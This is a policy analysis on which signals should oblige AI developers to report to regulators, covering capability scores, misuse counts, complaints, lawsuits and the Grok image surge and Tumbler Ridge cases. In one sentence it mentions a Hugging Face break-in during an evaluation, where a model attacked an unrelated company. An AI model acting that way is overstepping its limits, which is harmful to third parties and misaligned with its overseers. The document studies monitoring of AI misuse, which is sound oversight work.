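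A trigger based on jumps also avoids some measurement errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon is wrong by the same factor, and the ratio between two models' horizons is still correct.

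The starting point of the comparison can determine whether a report is required. Suppose a developer must report a doubling of the horizon, and releases four models in a row that each raise it by 20%. None of them doubles the horizon of the model before it. If the comparison starts from the last reported level, however, the fourth model requires a report because it has slightly more than doubled the horizon.

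A trigger based on a jump in scores has its own weaknesses. The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If a developer tests a model whose true pass rate is 50% on two fresh sets of 100 tasks, the second score will be at least ten points higher than the first about 9% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. Reusing the same tasks reduces this problem but makes them more likely to leak into training data. A model that already scores 95% can't gain ten points. A new developer has no previous report to compare with, even if its first model is the most capable in the world.

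It is also unclear whether equal jumps in score mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The discrepancy comes from tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which the leading models surpassed long ago, so it may matter less for a rule written now. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If that is right, a fixed threshold is easier to defend than a trigger based on jumps, because the regulator only has to decide that models above the threshold deserve attention.

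With doublings every 3.6 months, a developer that merely kept up with the trend would also have to report a doubling three or four times a year, which is close to routine quarterly reporting. To pick out abnormal progress, a regulator would have to set the trigger at something like a quadrupling in the same period, but an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would make it hard to distinguish a quadrupling from a doubling. A few fixed thresholds, with at least one always above the level already reached, as in the EU's Code, seem better as the main trigger. A jump in scores could prompt the regulator to check whether those thresholds are still appropriate.

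### Do high scores mean real help?

The best public evidence on this comes from a biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these models because they scored high on biology benchmarks, including some on which models had outperformed experts.

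Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% to 55.3%), but the difference could have been chance. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A trigger based on that kind of test might well have fired in mid-2025, when the laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether people finished.

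That doesn't make such a report a false alarm. Nine successes in total are far too few to show that the models made no difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result would trigger a report under a rule that required one whenever a trial could not rule out a doubling in the likelihood of success. The models are also old, and the gap between computer and laboratory results may have changed since.

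Software may have a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons based on benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He reconstructed the benchmark figures from a different index of model performance, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would be a reason not to treat a score as a forecast of harm.

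A regulator can't ask for an eight-week trial before every release, since Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after its predecessor. The regulator could instead commission a trial every year or so to find out what a given score means in practice, and adjust the reporting threshold accordingly.

### What a score can trigger

A capability score is good enough to trigger an early, confidential report on a model. Once the upper end of the score's interval crosses a fixed threshold for a particular danger, the developer should have to report before releasing the model or relying on it internally. The report should include the test settings and the developer's explanation of the result. The rule should also keep a trigger defined in words, like those in H.R. 9477, because a developer may learn that a model is dangerous in a way no test covers, and a regulator with only a numerical trigger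 would have to wait for someone to build a test.

The same score would be a poor reason to order a company to withdraw a model, because it measures only what the model can do under particular conditions. METR treats what a model is likely to do in practice as a separate question that needs different tests. A hacking score, for example, measures only the ability to hack, but the Hugging Face break-in also required a tendency to attack a company that had nothing to do with the evaluation.

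Like training compute, a capability score would be little help with an ongoing problem, such as delusions among a chatbot's users. The score also would not change if a criminal gang started using the model the day after the test.

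## Should aggregate misuse signals trigger a report?

A count of misuse could show that a criminal gang has started using a model, which a test of the model's abilities can't. But most of a developer's counts depend partly on how hard it looks for misuse. A trigger based on the wrong count could fail to fire when misuse doubles, and then fire because the developer has improved its monitoring.

### What developers count

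Sidhu and colleagues describe monitoring in layers. Fast classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into harmful and harmless, screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Slower and more thorough classifiers check whatever the fast ones have flagged, and other software periodically searches the stored logs for problems that the fast ones miss. People then have to sort through the alerts. A developer can get at least five different counts out of all this:

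| Count | What one unit is | What can raise it when misuse hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | A conversation that software marks as suspect | More use, or a more sensitive setting |
| Confirmed violations | A flag that a human reviewer upholds | More reviewers, or stricter rules |
| Banned accounts | An account that the developer closes | Banned users opening new accounts |
| Disrupted campaigns | A set of accounts that investigators link together | More investigators |
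| Referrals | A case that the developer sends to the police or a child-protection body | A looser standard for referral |

Campaigns are especially hard to aggregate because they vary so much in scale. The Chinese-linked espionage operation that used Claude Code would count as one campaign, and so would a small romance scam run by three people.

Companies also often use different denominators. OpenAI gives a share of weekly users, while Anthropic gives a rate per conversation. Anthropic's rate for severe cases was below 1 in 1,000 in a study of 1.5 million conversations, and Gomez and colleagues report that it rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Suppose every user of a chatbot has 20 conversations a week, and 1% of users misuse it in one of them. The rate is 1% per user but 0.05% per conversation, so two companies with identical problems could publish figures that differ by a factor of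 20.

### Why raw flags mislead

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The developer's classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

If misuse doubles, the classifier flags 1,800 harmful conversations instead of 900, and total flags rise by only 0.9%, to about 101,800. But if the developer retrains the classifier and the rate of false flags rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, total flags rise by nearly 10% even though misuse hasn't changed. A trigger set at a 5% rise in flags would therefore require a report after the retraining but not after misuse doubled.

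A second check helps a lot. Suppose a slower classifier rechecks all the flags and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 810 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so precision rises to about 45%. At five minutes per case, people could review the remaining flags in about 150 hours, compared with 8,400 hours for the original set. However, the developer would miss 190 harmful conversations instead of 100, and the second check would help less if its classifier made the same mistakes as the first.

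### Better detection looks like more misuse

Human review can remove false flags, but it can't recover cases that the classifier missed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful conversations, catches 45% of them and confirms 450. After a year of improving its monitoring, it catches 90% of the same number and confirms 900. Its published count has doubled, although people are misusing the model as often as before. A rival with twice as much misuse that catches only 20% of it would confirm 400 cases and appear safer than the first developer in either year.

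This can happen without cheating, though it also gives companies a reason to search less thoroughly for misuse. Counts of bans and referrals have the same flaw, since a developer can only ban or refer the people it finds.

Measuring a company's effort instead doesn't solve the problem. In May 2026, the social network X agreed to send Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, quarterly data for a year on how it handles reports of illegal hate and terrorist content (Ofcom, 2026). The first set of data showed that X had met its targets for reviewing reports more quickly, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X was removing the content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

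### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X, which xAI then owned, began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter real photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly from its X account. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

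The figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which Gomez and colleagues treat as the peak, seems to be an average. It matches a 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January by the researcher Genevieve Oh, described in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The 1.8 million images average about 8,300 an hour over the nine days, so the real peak was probably much higher.

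Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews. On 8 January X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, which it said followed "widespread reports" about Grok. Two days later xAI announced that it had stopped the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

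Grok's output rose from an average of about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000, so an aggregate trigger that compared each day with the week before would probably have required a report by 1 January. The deadline for reporting matters a great deal. If xAI had 24 hours to report, it would have told the regulator by 2 January, three days before Ofcom made contact. With the 15 days that SB 53 allows, the report could have arrived as late as 16 January, after X had restricted the feature twice.

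The choice of denominator also matters. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 sampled images contained people in minimal attire. The sample ran from 25 December to 1 January, mostly before the surge. If about half of Grok's images were already like this, the share used for a trigger would hardly have changed while the number of images rose fourteenfold. The number of images per active user would have shown the increase.

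A trigger based on xAI's own count of confirmed violations might never have fired. One woman said that she and her friends had complained to X about altered pictures of her and received no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation of its rules. The safety team also reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Three people who each checked an image every ten seconds for eight hours could confirm at most about 8,600 violations a day, and Grok was posting around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Once the staff reached their limit, further misuse would not raise the count.

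Scheduled self-assessment hadn't helped either. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Ofcom's was open in October, though Digital Policy Alert (2026) notes that Ofcom had decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. To be useful, a reporting duty has to fall on a company that holds the data.

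### The flagged user in Canada

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the town's secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter (O’Leary, 2026) that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the law firm Edelson, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. After the attacker's name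 became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

OpenAI had started loosening its referral criteria before the letter. The criteria now account for users who may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

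Canadian law has moved more slowly. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, but it had not become law by late September, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful conversations and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) adds that companies would have to disclose each report of harmful content or behaviour and how they dealt with it, with fines of up to the greater of 5% of global revenue or $20 million. British Columbia had also wanted a duty to report violent content to the police, but the bill doesn't contain one, as the province's attorney general complained in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

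No aggregate trigger would have helped in June 2025. If OpenAI had banned, say, 5,000 other accounts for violent content that month, this account would have raised the count to 5,001, and a count of that size can easily vary by 140 in either direction by chance. The useful information was in what one person had written. Only a rule about individual cases could have required OpenAI to report it, and the report would have helped only if the police had acted on it.

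Aggregate figures could still have led a regulator to question OpenAI's referral standard. A regulator that saw 5,000 bans for violence and ten referrals might have asked to examine a sample of the other 4,990 bans. A periodic data return could serve this purpose, but a trigger based on the number of referrals would work poorly, because that number should have risen when OpenAI loosened its criteria, whether or not its users became more violent.

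### Repairing the count

The simplest fix is to count only cases that a reviewer has confirmed. This removes the false flags, but the total still depends on how well the developer detects misuse and, as with Grok, on the number of reviewers.

A developer could also publish its detection rate next to the count. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of all misuse:

$$\text{estimated misuse} = \frac{\text{confirmed cases}}{\text{detection rate}}.$$

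In the earlier example, dividing the cases caught by the detection rate gives an estimate of 1,000 harmful conversations both before and after the developer improved its monitoring (450 / 0.45 and 900 / 0.9), and 2,000 for the careless rival (400 / 0.2). Better monitoring no longer looks like a rise in misuse, and the rival no longer looks safe. However, the detection rate is hard to measure. A tester can plant fake harmful conversations and count how many the system catches, but real criminals learn to get around filters, so the fakes are probably easier to spot. If the developer thinks it catches 45% and really catches 30%, its 450 cases represent 1,500 harmful conversations rather than 1,000.

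Random sampling avoids the detection problem. The developer picks conversations at random, whether or not anything has flagged them, labels each one and works out the share that is harmful, known as the prevalence. Better filters then can't inflate the figure. The sample has to be large enough, however. To estimate a prevalence of $p$ to within about 20% either way, with 95% confidence, takes roughly

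$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{0.2^2 \times p} \approx \frac{96}{p}$$

conversations. For a harm in 1 conversation in 200, that is about 19,000. For one in 100,000, as in the classifier example, it is 9.6 million. Small samples can be falsely reassuring: a developer that checks 10,000 conversations out of 100 million and finds nothing still can't rule out 30,000 harmful ones.

The Grok images were common enough for sampling to work well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images that probably showed children, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

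Definitions caused much more disagreement than chance did. Four groups measured the same account over roughly the same fortnight:

| Who measured | Dates of the images | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
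| Oh, in The Star | 5–6 January | Sexualised images | 85% |

If one company reported 41% and another 85%, a regulator couldn't tell whether the second was worse or just used a broader definition. Repeated measurements by one group are easier to interpret. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. That drop is too large to be explained by sampling, and it suggests that the restrictions on X had an effect. But the researchers could only sample what Grok posted in public. They noted that its app and website could still produce far more explicit images, and only xAI could count those.

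### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not post on a social network. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argues that mandatory reporting of flagged conversations would make companies monitor and disclose private exchanges on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights. It also objects that such reports come too late, when harm is already imminent, and would prefer to impose duties on companies in how they design their products.

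The disclosure part of this objection is fairly weak against an aggregate trigger, because the regulator would receive a number, not the conversations behind it. Very small numbers can identify someone, as "one referral in Tumbler Ridge" nearly does, but a rule could combine small places or withhold counts below five. The regulator can also collect some evidence without using anybody's data. Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test Grok on X from accounts and devices it controlled. Such tests can show what a chatbot will produce, though not how often people ask for it.

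The monitoring part is harder to answer. Developers already scan conversations, as the Canadian case shows, but random sampling means examining the conversations of people whom nobody suspects. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a good estimate takes about 96,000 conversations, all but about 96 of them innocent. The developer can reduce the intrusion, but not remove it, by stripping out names first, using software to label most of the conversations, and deleting the sample afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on de-anonymisation as a reason for concern even when a company pools its data or replaces names with codes. For harms so rare that estimating them takes millions of conversations, the intrusion seems hard to justify.

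Individual referrals are the most intrusive. Suppose that five of the 5,000 people banned for violent content would go on to attack somebody. Under a strict standard, companies refer 20 people to the police, including one of the five, while under a loose standard they refer 500, including four. Moving to the loose standard identifies three more attackers, but it also sends the police 477 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 159 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that to stop a school shooting, but legislators should make that decision rather than companies, which make it now.

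A developer that protects privacy by storing no logs for some customers will find less misuse among them. It should therefore report what share of its traffic it monitors, or its low count will look like evidence of safety.

### Which misuse figures should trigger a report

Neither raw flags nor unadjusted counts of confirmed violations, bans or referrals should trigger a report. They belong in a periodic data return, along with the detection rate and the share of traffic monitored. Bill C-34 would similarly require companies' safety plans to include moderation volumes and flagging statistics, according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. Without detection rates, though, those figures would make a company that monitors diligently look worse than one that doesn't.

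A rise in estimated prevalence is a reasonable trigger for misuse that is common and easy to define, such as sexualised images of real people. The regulator should write the definition, because a developer whose own rules permit something won't count it as misuse. The developer should sample at least weekly, compare the results with its earlier ones, and multiply the share of misuse by the amount of use, so that a surge like Grok's is still visible when total use also grows. When it changes its labelling method, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a month. If the old version finds 450 cases and the new one finds 900 in the same conversations, the difference comes from the method.

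For rare and very serious misuse, a single case should be enough to require a report. A sample would have to be enormous to include any such cases, and developers should report a confirmed attempt to make a nerve agent even in a month when the total number of attempts has fallen.

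## Should complaint volumes trigger a report?

A developer that searches less thoroughly for misuse finds less of it, but its users will still complain. They may also complain about harms that nobody at the company thought to test for. For example, a mother can write in because a chatbot has convinced her son that he is a prophet, even if the developer has no category for that harm.

Makers of household products often learn of hazards from complaints, and some keep quiet about them. Lincoln (2008), in *Hazardous Waits*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, examined 46 cases in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) penalised a company for reporting a hazard late. In every case the company had received several reports from consumers, and often hundreds, before it told the CPSC, and the average wait was 993 days. Hoover, for example, had counted 23 reports of an overheating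 switch in one vacuum cleaner by February 2001. By March 2003 it had 171, including 96 of fires, but it told the CPSC only in July 2004, after the agency had asked for a report. A rule requiring a report after 20 complaints about one fault would have alerted the CPSC more than three years earlier.

Lincoln's cases can't show how many false alarms such a rule would cause, because every one of the hazards led to a recall. Estimating that would also require a count of the safe vacuum cleaners that attract 20 complaints about hot switches. No single number seems likely to suit every product, either. A distributor of coffee makers received more than 300 complaints in 2009 about a handle that broke off, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Recall Roundup*. But a threshold of 100 would have missed the wall beds made by Bestar. The CPSC alleged that the company knew of 35 incidents, one of them fatal,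 before it reported them, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC's 2024 Year in Review*.

### Where complaints about AI go

People can complain about an AI product to its developer, the business whose app they were using, a consumer agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, or a state attorney general. Some go to the police or a journalist instead. Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept reports from anyone, while a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, relies on news coverage. Sidhu and colleagues mention that the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. One keen volunteer could therefore raise the number of submissions.

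These databases still depend mainly on the media, and *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) says they probably hold a small fraction of all incidents. Government agencies don't necessarily do better. The CPSC covers thousands of kinds of product, but in a decade it received only a few thousand reports of serious injuries or deaths directly from consumers, according to CBS News.

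The FTC's figures for ChatGPT are lower still. In 2025 the magazine WIRED requested every complaint that had mentioned the chatbot since its launch, and the agency sent about 200, covering the period up to that August. Many were about everyday matters such as cancelling a subscription, but at least seven described delusions, paranoia or similar crises. OpenAI's estimate implied about half a million possible cases of psychosis or mania a week. If ChatGPT had caused only one in a thousand of those, that would be about 500 people in a single week. A trigger based on complaints to the FTC would almost certainly have missed them.

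Developers presumably receive far more complaints than the FTC does, so a useful rule would have to cover the complaints that reach them.

### Why a raw count fails

Suppose that complaints about a chatbot rise from 200 to 600 a month while its users grow from 10 million to 40 million. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen by a quarter. At the old rate, 40 million users would have sent about 800 complaints. A second chatbot has lost half its users and still receives 200 complaints a month:

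| | Complaints a month | Users | Complaints per million users | Would a rule based on a doubled count fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing chatbot | 200 → 600 | 10 million → 40 million | 20 → 15 | Yes |
| Shrinking chatbot | 200 → 200 | 10 million → 5 million | 20 → 40 | No |

The rule would require a report on the chatbot that had improved but not on the one that had got worse. A fixed number of complaints would be no better. If every developer had to report at 500 complaints a month, the largest would report every month, while a companion app with 100,000 users could draw complaints from one in every 250 users without reaching the threshold.

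Dividing complaints by the number of users fixes only part of the problem, because few people who suffer harm complain, and the share who do can change quickly. If one in 100 complains, 200 complaints represent 20,000 harmed people. A new "report a problem" button that raised the share to three in 100 would produce 600 complaints from the same 20,000 people. News coverage can also raise the share, as it does with drug side effects, and so can a law firm advertising for clients. Organised campaigns may have little to do with safety. If a developer retired a popular model, its fans might send more complaints in a weekend than a dangerous fault would produce in a year.

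Other people never complain because they don't know that AI was involved. A rejected loan applicant sees the rejection letter but not the software that scored her application. Even if she suspects the software, she can't tell from her own case whether it treats people like her unfairly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many individual experiences can be understood only alongside others, and that reporting systems that don't combine them seem to have achieved little beyond the individual reports.

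### Which users are complaining?

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that combines individual complaints to find groups that send more than their share. If women under 30 make up 10% of a lender's applicants but send 25% of the complaints, the lender may be treating them worse than other applicants.

The test requires each group's share of users, $\mu^0$, and a tolerance, $\beta$, which is how over-represented a group may be among complaints before it is a concern. It flags a group when there is strong evidence that its share of complaints exceeds $\beta\mu^0$.

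Complaints arrive one at a time, and a regulator will want to check them as they come in. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for repeated checking. A regulator that ran a fresh test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dai and colleagues instead limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to a chosen level, $\alpha$, however long the test runs. With $m$ groups and $t$ complaints so far, the simplest version flags a group when its number of complaints reaches

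$$t\beta\mu^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\!\left(\frac{m\,(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}\right)}.$$

The first term is the number of complaints expected from a group exactly at the tolerated level. The second is a margin that allows for chance, repeated checks and the number of groups.

An AI regulator could treat the users of each model version as a group. Suppose a new version handles 20% of conversations, the tolerance is 1.5, and the regulator tracks ten groups with $\alpha$ at 5%. After 100 complaints, the test would flag the new version if at least 53 of them were about it. After 1,000 complaints, 373 would be enough. If the version's true share of complaints were 40%, the test would typically flag it after a little over 500 complaints, which the growing chatbot in the table would receive in less than a month.

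A second version of the test works like a gambler who bets, complaint by complaint, that a group is over-represented. If the group isn't over-represented, the gambler's money shouldn't grow on average, so a very large gain is good evidence that it is. With 29 groups and a 10% error level, the test flags a group once the money has grown 290-fold. The chance of this happening by luck is at most one in 290 for each group, so the chance of wrongly flagging any of the 29 is at most 10%.

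Dai and colleagues tried this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the US. They took the reports in the order they arrived and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With a tolerance of 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. However, the researchers already knew to select reports of myocarditis. In early 2021 somebody would first have had to suspect myocarditis, perhaps from case studies that doctors were publishing.

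Their other trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders, with applicants divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They had to simulate the complaints. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and in one simulation these applicants were the most likely to complain. At a tolerance of 1.2, the betting version of the test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 complaints, and the group it flagged had on average 1.7 times the typical risk. When the researchers instead made the applicants with the worst finances complain most, the test still found groups at about 1.65 times the typical risk. Raising the tolerance to 1.8 in the first simulation increased the wait to about 16,400 complaints. In one setting, a faster, less rigorous version of the test flagged groups with a risk only 5% above average.

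The method requires an assumption about how readily different groups complain. If a group files at most $b$ times as many complaints per case of harm as users in general, its true risk is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. With $\beta = 1.75$ and $b = 1.25$, the group's risk is at least 40% above average. But nobody can work out $b$ from the complaints alone. If a viral post made users of the new chatbot version 1.5 times as likely to complain about a given harm, a flag at a tolerance of 1.5 could occur without any extra harm.

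The basic version also assumes that complaints are independent of each other, an assumption that fails when 500 people send the same campaign letter. Like the comparisons between drugs, it can't detect a fault that affects every group equally. Neither trial used real complaints about an AI product, so it is unclear how large these problems would be in practice.

### A rule that counts lawsuits

The US has had a count-based reporting trigger for consumer products since 1991. Under Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over the same product model, each for death or "grievous bodily injury", end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a two-year period. It must report all three within 30 days of the third, and any later ones in that period within 30 days each. It doesn't have to disclose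 what it paid or admit that its product caused the injury.

Section 15 of the same law already required manufacturers to report defects and unreasonable risks, but that duty depends on the company's own assessment of the hazard. The CPSC (2010) calls section 37 a "safety net" for hazards that companies fail to report, deliberately or not, because the duty becomes automatic after the third case. Judge (2021), a lawyer who advises manufacturers, agrees in *Consumer Product Manufacturers* that section 37 leaves virtually no room for interpretation, and adds that events reportable under it are nearly always at least arguably reportable under section 15 too. The count therefore mostly catches companies that should have reported earlier, and the CPSC (2014) says it routinely checks section 37 reports for this.

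The rule seems to work poorly as a safety net. A Consumer Reports investigation found that the CPSC rarely learns of these lawsuits, partly because they often last longer than two years, according to FOX6's *Product safety warning system concerns* (2021). The CPSC had cited only two companies in 25 years for failing to report them. That could mean that nearly everyone complies, but outsiders can't easily check because the reports are confidential. At least one company did not comply. According to Lincoln, Briggs & Stratton, whose engines had caught fire in children's karts, failed to report lawsuits it had settled.

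Several details of the rule make it easy to miss a dangerous product:

- The two-year periods are fixed, and each starts on 1 January of an odd-numbered year. If a company settles two cases in December 2026 and two more in January 2027, it has nothing to report. Judge wrote that companies with fewer than three cases could "breathe a sigh of relief" when the count reset in January 2021.
- All three cases must concern the same model. The same fault in three different models doesn't count, although the CPSC says such a pattern would strongly suggest a duty to report under section 15.
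- Several lawsuits over one accident count as one, according to another of the agency's rules, CPSC (2010).
- The lawsuits must allege the right kind of injury. FindLaw's *Ending Secrecy in Defective Product Litigation* urged plaintiffs' lawyers to put the words "grievous bodily injury or death" in every complaint, or the law would remain largely ineffective.

A copy of section 37 would work even less well for chatbots. The law treats products as different models if they differ in any way that could affect safety, so the count of cases would presumably restart with each retrained version of a chatbot. A developer might have replaced a version years before the third case about it ended. The listed injuries are also mostly physical, such as amputations and severe burns. A user's psychosis would probably count only if it was likely to require a long hospital stay.

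The rule's best feature is that a company can't easily dispute whether the threshold has been met. Its main defect is that it doesn't require a report until litigation has ended. The original proposal would have required one as soon as anyone filed a lawsuit alleging death or serious injury. KSAT's *How early warnings about dangerous products may be missed* (2021) reports that Oriene Shin of Consumer Reports still wants every such lawsuit reported, while Judge thinks the law is fine as it is.

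### Voluntary reports

Some proposals for AI would rely on voluntary reports from people and companies. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333), a bill in the US House, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary programme to collect and track AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* says the bill also supports common definitions and a national database. Both would also help with any mandatory rule.

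Croxton and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2024, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. They expected companies to take part because reports would be confidential and would earn them public trust and favour with enforcement agencies. Lincoln's cases give reason to doubt this, because those companies had a legal duty to report and still waited almost three years on average. However, he studied only companies that the CPSC had penalised for reporting late.

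Voluntary schemes work better for outside researchers, who usually want to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. A researcher's report can include the steps to reproduce the fault, so an engineer can confirm it the same day. One such report may be more useful than 1,000 complaints that a chatbot "acted strangely". But the number of reports depends on how many researchers are looking and what interests them, so it would make a poor trigger.

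### A rule for complaints

Raw complaint volume shouldn't trigger a report. Developers should include complaints in their periodic data returns, broken down by model version and kind of harm, with the number of users and conversations for each version. They should also say when they changed the complaint form, so that officials don't mistake an increase caused by the new form for a new danger.

Lawsuits and formal claims of death or serious injury need no threshold. A developer could report each one within days of receiving it, whichever version was involved. The rule should cover serious psychiatric harm. Like section 37, it should also let the developer deny that its product was to blame. Some claims will be unfounded, but reading a few dozen is a small burden compared with the delay of waiting for three to settle.

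A disproportionate share of complaints about one version, or from one group of users, is a reasonable trigger. It wouldn't be set off by growth in total use or by publicity that made all users equally ready to complain. The regulator should choose the groups and the tolerance, and the developer should have to explain the result as well as report it. The trigger would only work for products that attract a lot of complaints. If a small developer had received 30, an official could read them all in an afternoon, but the test wouldn't flag the new version in the earlier example unless it accounted for at least 21 of them.

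## Should a rise above the normal rate trigger a report?

Comparing groups of users can't reveal a harm that grows for all of them at once. Detecting such a harm requires comparing its current rate with its past rate. Among AI harms, the best-known candidate for this comparison is OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania. Some users will always show these signs, so a regulator would learn something new only from a change in the rate.

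### What OpenAI measured

The 0.07% estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and covers only possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Those signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the shares would count them more than once.

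Gomez and colleagues mistakenly include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure. The correct figure for psychosis, mania and suicidal planning together is between 0.15% and 0.22%. If a regulator made the same mistake when setting a baseline, the problem would appear to have at least doubled in the first accurate report.

Wired multiplied the 0.07% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people, according to Futurism. This figure includes everyone with possible signs, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI says that mental health symptoms exist in every society, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that small differences in method can change the figures significantly, and that later measurements may not be comparable with these.

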